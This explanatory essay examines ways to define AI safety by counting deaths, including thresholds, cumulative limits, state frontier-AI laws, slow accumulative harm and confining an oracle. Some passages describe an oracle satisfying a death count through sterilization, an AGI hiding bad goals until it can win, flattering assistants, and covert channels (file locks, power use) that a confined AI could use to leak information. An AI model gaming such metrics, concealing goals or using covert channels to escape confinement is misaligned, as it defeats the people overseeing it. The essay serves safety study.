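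Soares's definition limits the chance of many deaths, with the number of deaths *N* set at a billion and the probability *p* at 50%. In the same passage, Yudkowsky also gives a different test, which requires at least one survivor: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment" ("alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its builders intend).

Two hypothetical systems in a world of 8 billion people show how large the difference can be. System A has a 40% chance of killing everyone, and System B has a 60% chance of killing 1.5 billion people. Otherwise, each system kills nobody.

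| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 1 billion deaths at most 50% | 40%: safe | 60%: unsafe |
| Never more than 2 billion deaths | 8 billion possible: unsafe | 1.5 billion possible: safe |
| Expected deaths at most 1 billion | 3.2 billion: unsafe | 0.9 billion: safe |
| Always at least one survivor | None possible: unsafe | At least 6.5 billion: safe |
| Never more than 1 billion excess deaths, if a rival would otherwise kill everyone | At most 0: safe | At most −6.5 billion: safe |

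Soares's rule is the only one that prefers A, because it treats every outcome above a billion deaths alike. Most people would surely prefer B. The bottom row shows that comparing against a baseline can hide any number of deaths, because no system can produce excess deaths if a rival would kill everyone anyway.

One weakness of measuring safety by expected deaths is that a 1% chance of killing everyone counts the same as the certain loss of 80 million people. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone ends human history. Anyone who agrees needs a separate limit on the chance that nobody survives.

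### An oracle asked to minimize deaths

Counting gets more dangerous when the count is the system's goal. A commenter on one of Armstrong's posts about oracles imagined a user asking an oracle how to minimize the number of future human deaths. The oracle prints a DNA sequence for people to insert into their genes. The commenter asked whether readers would use it, and whether they would trust everyone else not to. Others then worked out what the sequence might do.

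If everybody dies eventually, the total number of future deaths equals the number of people now alive plus the number born later. The following figures are invented, apart from the rough number of deaths per year:

| What the sequence does | Human deaths in the first year | Human deaths in 150 years | Humans alive after 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 million | 15 billion | 8 billion |
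| Makes everyone sterile | 60 million | 8 billion | 0 |
| Kills everyone at once | 8 billion | 8 billion | 0 |
| Turns everyone into another species | 0 | 0 | 0, by that name |

A system that sterilized everyone would pass a test based on future deaths, because there would be 7 billion fewer of them. It would pass a test based on long-run excess deaths for the same reason, and it would meet Soares's definition because it kills nobody. Counting the people alive at a fixed date, late enough for the missing births to lower the count, would solve this. The required number, *S*, would be better set at what the population needs to sustain itself than at the whole population expected on the baseline. With the higher figure, a contraceptive that couples freely chose to use would make the oracle unsafe. It would also be better to treat sterility that nobody agreed to as an injury.

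Killing everyone now and sterilizing everyone both result in 8 billion deaths over 150 years, so the two rank equally by total future deaths. One commenter objected that killing people is unnecessary because it doesn't improve the total once births have stopped, and that only a rule that gives less weight to later deaths would favor delaying them. Another replied that killing everyone is easier than changing them and removes the risk that somebody has a child anyway.

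This plan would show up in Soares's count of people killed, in a count of excess deaths over a single year, and in a count of lost years of life. If people now have 40 years left on average, killing everyone would take away 320 billion years of life. Sterilizing everyone would take no years from the living, so counting lost years would leave the loophole about births open. Counting deaths over one year would also miss a poison that acts in the second year, which is a reason to add a check on survivors at a later date.

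The last plan in the table came from a commenter who suggested changing people, without hurting them, until they could no longer breed with *Homo sapiens*. No humans would be left, though nobody would have died. Someone else pointed out that members of the new species would then ask the same question about themselves. A definition of safety based on human deaths, including excess deaths over any period, would allow this plan. Requiring a minimum number of surviving humans would rule it out, but would also rule out a harmless gene therapy that happened to make people a different species by a biologist's definition. Someone could also stretch the definition of "human" the other way, and meet the minimum by counting simulated people.

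A better fix is to count individuals, following the 8 billion people alive at the start and their descendants, whatever species a biologist would assign them to. But a person might be altered so deeply that she remembers nothing and wants nothing she wanted before. To decide whether she had survived, the people counting would first have to settle a question about personal identity.

In the same thread, one commenter expected users to routinely ask the oracle about the consequences of its advice. Another replied that the question is too broad to answer fully, and that the oracle can't identify which consequences matter to people unless it already understands human values. The hospital could ask directly about sterility once somebody had thought of it. But an oracle trying to minimize a count would search for whatever its users hadn't thought of, so a count does less damage as a test of finished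 answers than as a goal.

### Harms that kill nobody

Even with all these corrections, a count of deaths wouldn't change if the oracle's compound blinded a billion people. Health statisticians account for injuries by multiplying the years lived with a disability by a weight between 0 and 1, then adding the result to the years lost to early death. If blindness had a weight of 0.2, a billion people living blind for 40 years would lose the equivalent of 8 billion years of life, as much as if 200 million people had each died 40 years early. The method works, but somebody has to choose the weight, and blind people may not agree that their years are worth a fifth less.

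Captivity is harder to account for by counting deaths, because it can reduce them. If a government followed an oracle's advice and locked everyone indoors, there would be almost no road accidents, and excess deaths might well be negative. Two replies to Soares's post describe milder futures of this kind. Aleksi Maunu mentioned permanent surveillance that stops the development of advanced AI, and Linch mentioned economic stagnation. Both futures prevent a disaster but leave people worse off than they could have been.

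Loss of control may not show up in the number of deaths until it is too late to act. Yudkowsky expects an AGI with bad goals to give no sign of them until it is nearly certain of winning. Expected deaths would capture the danger earlier because they include deaths that might follow a loss of control, but only if somebody can estimate the probability.

Soares concedes much of this. He says that safety is only part of the problem and that the goal is for things to go well in the long run. Neither he nor Yudkowsky demands proof or certainty, and Yudkowsky doesn't require the AGI to share exact human values. A commenter, ThomasW, objected to replacing "safety" with the wider goal because each AI researcher would interpret "near-optimal outcomes" as whatever they already wanted. This is probably the best argument for counting, since people who disagree completely about what a good future would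 be can still agree on whether a billion people have died.

### Choosing the number

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares derives the figure of a billion. The simplest defense, that the exact number hardly matters, fails for an oracle that acts through recipes and doctors, since a bad drug could kill ten people or ten million. One reader of Soares's post claimed that an AGI would preserve either nearly all of humanity or none of it, which would support the defense. If the only possible outcomes are no deaths and 8 billion deaths, then P(*D* > *N*) is the same for every *N* from zero up to just below 8 billion, and expected deaths are 8 billion times that probability, so limiting one limits the other.

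*N* could also be the largest loss humanity could recover from. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people by most estimates, and a billion deaths would be a smaller share of the world's population, about an eighth. This limit is a reasonable way to define a catastrophe that ends civilization, but it would be a terrible definition of safety, because an accident that killed 900 million people would fall within it.

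Comparing AI with risks that people already accept leads to the opposite extreme. If a fatal air crash kills 150 people on average, one crash in 16 million flights means about one expected death per 100,000 flights. A single AI deployment that could kill a billion people would match the expected deaths from one flight only if its chance of killing them were about one in 100 trillion. No test could establish a probability that low. The comparison is also unfair because one flight benefits a few hundred passengers, while one AI system might benefit everybody.

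It seems more sensible to set the limit on deaths according to the benefit of each use, as doctors do with chemotherapy. A hospital might tolerate a 2% death rate from a drug for pancreatic cancer but no deaths from a cold remedy, even if the same oracle proposed both. Soares agrees with the general principle, noting that ordinary engineering doesn't treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else.

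### Thresholds from expected harm

AI companies face this problem in practice when they decide which dangerous abilities should trigger stronger safeguards. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several ways to draw the line for biological weapons. One is a risk threshold, which sets an unacceptable level of risk based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The Forum notes that this measures risk directly but is hard to implement reliably because the estimates are so uncertain. It sees an emerging consensus around testing instead whether a system gives significant help to non-experts.

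Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to base common thresholds on expected harm. For each way of misusing a system, they multiply three numbers, written here with *A* for attempts to avoid a second *N*:

E[*H*] = *A* × *P* × *h*

*A* is the number of attempted attacks per year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm from each success. The calculation subtracts the harm expected without AI, adds up the results, and then applies a multiplier for how widely the developer releases the system. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and can be higher if anyone can copy and modify the model. Confinement fits this scheme because it makes the multiplier very small.

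For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion. To bring this below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Under their assumptions, only keeping the model inside the company clearly achieves this.

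The researchers say that most of the inputs are their own guesses. They also assume that AI does nothing to help defenders, although about 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes like phishing, where they think defensive AI is most mature. Even if defenders prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain, so the finding about public access is fairly robust. The other figures are much less robust. The $1 billion benchmark comes from laws about single incidents, whereas the $68 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, and an expected value doesn't show whether the harm comes from many thefts or one disaster.

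For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues finally propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards if it can complete, at least some of the time, a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. No model released before 2026 had managed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They prefer this yes-or-no threshold because it is harder to dispute than a particular probability. The harm model explains why the ability matters, but the threshold doesn't depend on that model or use the dollar figure.

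For biological weapons, they keep the formula and measure harm in casualties, but decline to give a number. Sophisticated modern attacks have a base rate of effectively zero, nobody has observed the full chain of steps succeed, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each step, but there is no record to check their estimates against.

The formula's structure is still informative because it multiplies an attacker's chances of getting through each stage, such as choosing a pathogen, producing it and delivering it. If AI raises the chance of getting through the planning stage from 50% to 100%, but the chance of turning the pathogen into a usable weapon stays at 1%, the overall chance of success still can't exceed 1%. Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on this limit for long, because laboratory automation and biological design tools are weakening the practical barriers.

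They stopped counting harm for AI systems that automate AI research, because the danger from those systems can arise in many ways. Their threshold is a model that speeds up AI progress to at least five times its earlier rate for at least three months. On an index of AI capabilities, Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days up to the release of Mythos Preview, about 2.7 times the trend, so Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold. This threshold can signal loss of control before anyone has died, but it measures only speed, and only after the acceleration has happened.

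The hospital could use the same multiplication for its cancer drug. If it plans to treat 2,000 patients, estimates a 5% chance that the compound is toxic, and expects a toxic compound to kill 30% of them, the expected number of deaths is 30. Starting with a trial on 20 patients would expose 1% as many people, reduce the expected deaths during the trial to 0.3, and give the hospital data to correct its 5% estimate. The hospital has no comparable figures for the poisonous intermediate product in the same recipe. It would have to guess how many people might misuse the recipe, how often they would succeed, and how many people each success would kill.

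## How can harm spread thinly over time pass every test?

Anyone who sets a limit on deaths also has to choose the period over which to count them. The hospital's estimate of 30 deaths covered one drug, while Anterola and colleagues counted the cost of cybercrime by the year. If the count resets after each period, a system can stay under the limit every time and still do any amount of harm, given enough time.

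Suppose a rule calls a system safe if it causes no more than one million excess deaths a year. If farmers everywhere follow an oracle's advice on pesticides and the residue in food kills 900,000 people a year, the oracle passes the test every year. In year 1,112, the total number of deaths exceeds one billion, the figure in Soares's definition.

Let *X*ₜ be the excess deaths in year *t* and *m* the yearly limit. The rule requires *X*ₜ ≤ *m* for every *t*. A system that causes *m* − *ε* deaths each year, where *ε* is any small positive amount, always passes, but after *T* years the total is *T*(*m* − *ε*), which grows without bound. A tighter limit above zero only delays when the total reaches a given size. If the limit is 10,000 deaths a year and the system causes 9,000, the total passes a billion in year 111,112. A limit of zero would prevent this accumulation, but it would also rule out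 nearly every effective medicine.

Measuring harm per answer has the same flaw. If the hospital bars only answers that it expects to kill more than one patient, an oracle that gives 10,000 answers a year, each with 0.9 expected deaths, would be expected to kill 9,000 patients a year without breaking the rule.

If the harm is a by-product of something that raises the system's score, like crop yields, the best-scoring plan within the limit will often cause about as much harm as the limit allows. A factory with a pollution permit has the same incentive to pollute up to the permitted amount.

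### Decline without excess deaths

Thin harm doesn't have to kill anyone. Suppose that because of an oracle's advice, each generation is nine tenths the size of the one before. In a rich country, where about 2.1 children per woman keep the population level, this means about 1.9 children. Starting from 8 billion people:

| Generations | Share of the original population | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7.2 billion |
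| 10 | 35% | 2.8 billion |
| 20 | 12% | 970 million |
| 50 | 0.5% | 41 million |

Fifty generations take about 1,400 years. The decline would never break a rule that allowed the population to fall by up to 15% per generation. As with the DNA sequence that sterilized everyone, a count of excess deaths would eventually make the oracle look beneficial.

Many countries already have birth rates below 1.9, and few people would call one generation at that rate a catastrophe. If couples freely choose small families, it may not be a harm. The test is flawed because it compares each generation only with the last, so its result is the same at 7 billion people as at 41 million.

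### Harm too small to see

The pesticide would raise the world's yearly deaths by only 1.5%, so statisticians might well miss it. In 2022 the World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic had caused 14.9 million excess deaths over two years, with a range from 13.3 to 16.6 million. That range spans 3.3 million deaths, more than the 1.8 million the pesticide would cause in two years.

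More years of data help, but less than one might expect. Suppose yearly deaths vary at random around a known expected number, typically by about *σ* = 1 million, and investigators raise the alarm once the average excess is twice as large as its own statistical uncertainty. The uncertainty in an average over *n* years is *σ*/√*n*. If the harm is *h* deaths a year, the alarm comes after about *n* = (2*σ*/*h*)² years, by which time *nh* = 4*σ*²/*h* people have died:

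| Extra deaths per year | Years until the alarm | Deaths by then |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 5 | 4.5 million |
| 100,000 | 400 | 40 million |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 400 million |

Because *h* is in the denominator, a smaller yearly harm kills more people before anybody notices. The calculation also makes the harm look easier to detect than it would be. Real mortality changes as populations age and medicine improves, and nobody could project an expected number of deaths 400 years ahead.

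Statisticians often estimate expected deaths from recent years. If they average the last five, then after five years of steady poisoning the expected number includes the 900,000 victims, and the measured excess is zero. In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly described a similar mistake among fisheries scientists, which he called the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so nobody noticed how far the stocks had fallen over a century.

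A comparison group is a better way to find harm that is spread thinly. The hospital can give its compound to half of the patients in a trial and compare their livers with those of the other half. It can also track deaths from one rare cause instead of total deaths, because a few hundred extra cases would stand out. But if everyone eats the same food, there is no untreated group to compare against.

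### Harm that is far away

Discounting makes distant harm look small even when everyone can foresee it. Economists divide the weight of a harm *t* years away by (1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the annual discount rate. At 3%, a billion deaths 500 years from now count about as much as 380 deaths today. Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* that at 5%, a single death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

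Discounting can also make an endless harm look finite. If each year's deaths count for 97% as much as the previous year's, then 900,000 deaths a year forever add up to a discounted total of 900,000/0.03, or 30 million. A limit of 40 million on that total would allow the poisoning to continue forever.

There are good reasons to discount money, because it can earn interest in the meantime and people in the future may be richer and need it less. Parfit argued that such reasons should be counted separately, since they don't show that a death matters less because it comes later. Uncertainty about the future is a better reason to discount deaths, but the probabilities can account for it. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change took roughly this approach, discounting the welfare of future people by only 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity dies out first. At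 that rate, a billion deaths in 500 years still count as much as 607 million today. The case for a 3% rate is even weaker for a safety criterion that counts deaths than it is in economics.

### The harmless torturers and the self-torturer

Parfit also asked whether anyone does wrong when each contribution is too small to notice. In his example of the harmless torturers, a thousand torturers each start with one victim. Each torturer turns up the current on his victim's machine a thousand times, and the victim ends in agony, although he can't feel any single step. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns up the current by one step on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

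Parfit thought it obvious that the torturers act wrongly. One explanation is that pain can get worse by less than the sufferer can notice, so each torturer causes a thousand tiny increases in pain that together are as bad as one victim's agony. Parfit knew that many people deny that unnoticeable pains exist, so he offered another explanation. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, provided the person acting knows that enough others are doing the same.

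Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that a single act matters. He reasoned that if no press changed what a victim would say about his pain, the victim would say the same at the end as at the beginning. So some presses make a difference, and each torturer risks making one of them. Julia Nefsky replied that "in pain" is a vague term, like "bald", and that a series of presses can take a victim from comfort to agony without any single press making the difference.

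Kagan's argument seems strong enough for deaths. No year's residue makes any particular person feel worse, but among 8 billion people it kills some, and those deaths add up. Nefsky's objection is stronger for harms that lack a sharp threshold like the one between life and death, such as a slow loss of skill or trust.

*The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Warren Quinn, 1990) applies the puzzle to a single person. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, which passes an electric current through his body. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may go up one setting in return for $10,000, and he may never go back down. Every week the trade looks worth making. After 1,000 weeks he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would give it all back to return to 0.

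Quinn concluded that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look better when he gets there. This amounts to a cumulative limit. No setting is clearly the right one, because the reasons for stopping at 15 apply almost equally to 16. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997) denied that neighbouring settings are always equally painful. If someone rates each setting many times, the average rating must rise somewhere between 0 and 1,000, so some steps add more pain than they seem to. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) accepted the vagueness. In their view, a life mostly free of pain is a project that no single step ruins, and a reasonable person may stop at any of many points as long as he does stop. This helps people who write safety rules, because they can defend having a cumulative limit without proving that the exact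 number is right.

A test can miss harm that builds up over time, as in the self-torturer's case, or across agents, as in the torturers' case. If a thousand oracles each caused 900,000 deaths a year, each would pass the annual test, but together they would kill 900 million people in the first year.

### "A single incident" in American law

At least three American states have written thresholds of this kind into law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful AI models, which the laws call frontier models, to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The California text, which the archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from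 a single incident". In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The amended definition in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same threshold, the same three types of conduct and the same reference to a single incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) confirms that the amendment is final, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. An Illinois law that takes effect the same day uses a "virtually identical" definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

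Earlier versions of the California and New York laws could have covered more. The July 2025 draft analyzed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) set a threshold of more than 100 people, but the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A year of small attacks might well count as a course of conduct. The final law halved the threshold and dropped those words. The first New York version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and did not require them to come from one incident. It also barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amendment repealed that text.

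A few hypothetical cases show what the current wording leaves out:

| Case | Catastrophic risk under the current definitions? |
|---|---|
| An AI system, unsupervised, attacks a hospital network and 60 patients die | Yes |
| It makes 50 separate attacks, each killing 40 patients | Probably not, despite 2,000 deaths |
| An oracle's cancer drug slowly kills 2,000 patients | No, because the oracle did none of the three listed things |
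| Pesticide residue kills 900,000 people a year | No, for the same reason |

The second answer is uncertain because neither California's law nor New York's defines the standalone term "incident", and a court might treat a whole campaign as one incident. In California, the decision to drop the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would count against that reading.

These two laws also cover some smaller harms by requiring developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include any loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. California will publish yearly summaries of these reports from 2027 and New York from 2028. Someone could then add up the deaths, but even a high total would not make them a catastrophic risk under either law.

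The legislators wanted to settle which dangers a developer must plan for and disclose, which is a narrower aim than defining safety. A single event is easier to trace to one model than a slow rise in liver disease, and drug regulation and liability law already exist for the slow rise. Their definition would still be unsuitable for an oracle, because any harm an oracle does is likely to affect one patient at a time.

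### Totals, windows and states

Engineers have a standard way to write such limits down, the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. At each step *t* the world is in some state *s*ₜ, the system takes an action, and chance and the action together determine the next state. Each step brings a reward *r*ₜ and a cost *c*ₜ. The task is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that solves

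maximize E[Σ *γ*ᵗ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *γ*ᵗ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

where E is the average over chance, *d* is the limit, and *γ* is a discount factor slightly below 1. Mathematicians like the discount factor because it keeps endless sums finite. As the pesticide shows, it also keeps endless harm under a finite limit.

The framework allows other constraints. In the table, *c*ₜ is the number of excess deaths in year *t*, and the limits are only illustrations:

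| Constraint | Formula | Pesticide, 900,000 deaths a year | Generations shrinking by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | *c*ₜ ≤ 1 million for every *t* | Always passes | Always passes |
| Long-run average | E[*c*₁ + … + *c*_T]/*T* ≤ 1 million as *T* grows | Always passes | Always passes |
| Discounted total | E[Σ 0.97ᵗ *c*ₜ] ≤ 40 million | Always passes | Always passes |
| Expected total | E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ 10 million | Fails in year 12 | Always passes |
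| Total in every outcome | Σ *c*ₜ ≤ 10 million with certainty | Fails in year 12 | Always passes |
| State of the world | Population ≥ 6 billion at every *t* | May always pass | Fails in generation 3 |

Only a limit on the undiscounted total is sure to rule out the pesticide. If the limit applies to the expected total, it still allows a small chance of killing everyone. Requiring the total to stay within the limit in every outcome removes that chance. One way to do this is to treat the unused part of the limit as a budget *b*ₜ, with *b*ₜ₊₁ = *b*ₜ − *c*ₜ, and forbid any action that could take it below zero. *Sauté RL* (Sootla and colleagues, 2022) adds a discounted version of this budget to the system's description of the world, so that the system can take account of how much is left.

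Cumulative limits are still easy to evade. If lives saved count as negative deaths, an oracle that prevents 600,000 deaths a year for 50 years could then kill 30 million people and still have a net total of zero. The harm formula of Richens and colleagues avoids this because it never lets one patient's gain cancel another's loss. A developer could also retire the oracle when its budget runs low and release version 2 with a new one. To prevent that, and to deal with the thousand oracles, the total has to include successors and copies, so some authority must divide one budget among competing developers.

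A limit over every time window is less drastic than a lifetime total. It requires

*X*ₜ₊₁ + … + *X*ₜ₊w ≤ *B*(*w*) for every starting year *t* and every length *w*

Because the windows overlap, a system can't get around the limit by causing a million deaths in December and another million in January. How strict the rule is over longer periods depends on how *B*(*w*) grows. If it grows by a million with each extra year, the rule is equivalent to the annual limit, and if it stays at 10 million for windows of any length, the rule is a lifetime limit. A middle course is to set *B*(*w*) at √*w* million. The pesticide fails this test within two years, because it causes 1.8 million deaths in that time and the limit is 1.41 million. The rule would allow 10 million deaths over a century, but a billion only over a million years.

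The criterion in the last row of the table limits the state of the world instead of the change at each step. The shrinking population breaks a floor of 6 billion in the third generation, when it reaches 5.8 billion, however slowly it declined. But a floor may never detect the pesticide's harm, since about 130 million births a year can easily offset 900,000 deaths. A criterion therefore needs both a total and a floor. The floor must also stay fixed. If officials reset it to match each new generation, they are again comparing one step with the next. Some measures of an AI system's impact have the same weakness.

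A floor can also trigger a warning too late. By the time the population reaches 6 billion, small families may be so normal that the decline continues anyway. Control engineers deal with this by limiting the system to states from which it can still stay above the floor forever. This requirement is much stronger, and applying it depends on knowing which trends people can reverse.

### What a lifetime limit costs

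Useful systems also use up a cumulative limit. Suppose each answer from the hospital's oracle carries a one-in-a-million risk of a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ:

| Answers | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% |

If the hospital will accept a lifetime risk of 1%, it has to switch the oracle off after about 10,050 answers. At 1,000 answers a day, that happens on the eleventh day. With any fixed risk per answer, however small, the lifetime risk eventually exceeds any limit below 100%.

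The oracle can stay in use forever only if each answer is safer than the last, by enough that the risks have a finite sum. For example, if answer number *n* carries a risk of 0.01/(*n*(*n* + 1)), the risks add up to 1%. But the thousandth answer must then carry a risk of about one in 100 million, and the millionth about one in 100 trillion, which is again far too low to test.

Whether the risks from each answer are independent matters a lot here, as independence did for the two AGIs in parallel universes. If the one in a million is the chance that the oracle has a hidden flaw that would show up in its first answer, then a million answers are no riskier than one. Real systems probably have some flaws shared across answers and some new risk from each question.

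A lifetime limit may also ban the safer option. If doctors working alone run a two-in-a-million risk of the same disaster with each decision, switching the oracle off after 10,050 answers doubles the risk of every later decision. For harms that a hospital or a society can recover from, letting the limit grow with the good the system does makes more sense, as does comparing the result with what people would do without the system. Extinction is different because nobody would be left to benefit. Any fixed yearly chance of extinction makes it practically certain in the long run, so the yearly chance has to keep falling.

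### Harms that don't simply add up

The harms discussed so far can be added together, but some recent work on AI risk is about slow damage that is harder to add up. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", much as the state laws require a single incident. In the accumulative type she describes, smaller harms, usually treated as matters of ethics or social policy, gradually weaken economic and political structures until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

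On this account, the order of events matters. A country with trusted courts and a working government might survive a huge cyberattack, but collapse under the same attack twenty years later if those institutions had weakened by then. The running total of deaths would barely rise before the collapse. A constraint on the state of the world suits the problem better, but someone would first have to find a way to measure a society's resilience.

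In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a decline in human influence that doesn't need a trigger. Governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI systems take over those roles, that dependence weakens and people lose influence, although each replacement may look sensible when it happens. They cite a 2002 paper in which Bostrom described humanity's potential or core values eroding slowly. He argued that this could still matter for policy because choices made soon might decide whether it happens.

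The same thing could happen on a smaller scale in the hospital. Doctors first ask the oracle about the hardest cases, then about all of them, and eventually the medical school stops teaching diagnosis. Survival rates might rise at every stage, so counting deaths would not reveal the hospital's growing dependence on the oracle. A yearly drill in which doctors treat patients without the oracle would reveal it, because the drill tests whether the hospital could still switch the machine off.

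*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts like these two scenarios for assuming, explicitly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose power. The objection is reasonable, because advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and investors, and a society whose institutions were failing might not keep providing them. The decline could then stall before it became irreversible, though people might still be much worse off.

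Evidence about slow harm from today's systems is thin. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) define "trajectory neglect" as underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, because safety tests concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. In their example, someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the replies may make it harder for that person to consider other explanations. The researchers offer this as a possibility to investigate and don't claim that it usually happens.

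The cited experiments had mixed results. In one, three weeks of repeated conversations with a flattering AI system affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. A four-week experiment on chatbot use found no significant effect from the assigned types of chat. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but because the extra use was their choice, their problems may have led to it rather than resulted from it.

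Li and colleagues would match the evidence required before release to how a system will be used, rather than ask developers to rule out every long-term harm. A tool for one isolated task would need less study than a personal adviser that people consult for years. Monitoring also has drawbacks. To spot a harmful pattern in someone's conversations, a company has to keep and read them, and that record could itself be used to manipulate the person.

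## Can safety be defined by limiting what leaves the box?

Slow harm is hard to measure in time to stop it. Some definitions of safety avoid this problem by limiting how much information leaves the box, without referring to victims at all. The reasoning is that an oracle can only affect people through what they learn from it. An inspector can check such a limit before anyone gets hurt.

### How information leaks

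Lampson sorted the leaks from a confined program by the kind of channel they use. Storage channels are places where the program can write and someone outside can read. Some are hard to recognize. For example, many systems stop one program from opening a file while another is writing to it, so a confined program can signal 1 by opening a file and 0 by closing it. A second program reads the signal by trying to open the same file.

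The bill is a legitimate channel, because it exists to carry information out. Lampson thought a standard form could cut what it leaks to "a few bits or tens of bits". The load on the machine is a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information. Babcock and colleagues add that an AI system might also send messages through the pattern of its power use. A suitable code can get a message through even a very faint effect of this kind reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

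Lampson proposed blocking legitimate and covert channels by "masking" them, which means the caller decides in advance everything the program sends over them. For example, a customer can work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system can slow the program down to a fixed schedule. The hospital could mask its oracle's running time and power use. It could not usefully mask the printer, because the researcher would then have to write the four pages without the oracle.

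### A definition that allows no leaks

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined zero leakage exactly and called it noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second sees. SRI, the research institute where they worked, credits the theory as a formal basis for military systems that hold information at several levels of secrecy.

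They model a computer as a machine that receives a sequence of commands *w*, each labelled with the user who gave it. In simplified notation, let *out*(*u*, *w*) be what user *u* sees after that sequence, and let *w* − *G* be the same sequence with every command from group *G* deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with group *G*′ if

*out*(*u*, *w*) = *out*(*u*, *w* − *G*) for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G*′

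A "user" can be a program, so *G* could contain just the oracle and *G*′ just the researcher. The researcher types a question, the oracle writes an answer, and she collects the printout. Noninterference requires the printout to be the same if we delete the oracle's command to write the answer, leaving hers unchanged.

Because the definition compares two runs, nobody can check it by reading the output of one. A printed "yes" leaks information only if the machine would have printed something different in the other run, and a censor who approves each page can't tell whether it would have. For a similar reason, *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* states that security properties "cannot be captured by simply outlawing certain behaviours".

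A noninterfering oracle can't manipulate its readers, but it can't help them either. A printout helps the researcher only if it leads her to do something she wouldn't have done without the oracle. If the page would be the same without the oracle, so would her decisions and their results. A blank page meets the definition, and so does a leaflet the hospital wrote. So every useful oracle must violate noninterference for at least one question.

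Goguen and Meseguer also describe a weaker policy, channel control, which suits an oracle better. It lets two groups communicate only through a named set of commands. Deleting any other command the first group issues must not change what the second group sees. If the only command in the set is "print an answer", the policy is a precise version of "the system stays in its box".

Goguen and Meseguer's definition doesn't cover everything that might leave the box. They note that users can presumably get information in ways outside the system, which they don't try to describe, so the definition could miss a radio signal picked up in the next room. It also doesn't restrict what passes through the permitted channel, so an oracle that prints a lethal recipe satisfies it.

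### Counting bits

Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels, instead of closing them, for customers who could tolerate some leakage. The same approach can apply to the printer. A bit is the information that settles a choice between two options. An answer chosen from a list of *n* carries at most log₂ *n* bits, where log₂ *n* is the power to which 2 must be raised to give *n*.

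| What the oracle may print | Possible answers | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.6 |
| The number of a compound on a list | 1,024 | 10 |
| Any small, drug-like molecule (a common rough estimate) | 10⁶⁰ | 199 |
| Four pages of 3,000 keyboard characters each | 95¹²⁰⁰⁰ | about 79,000 |

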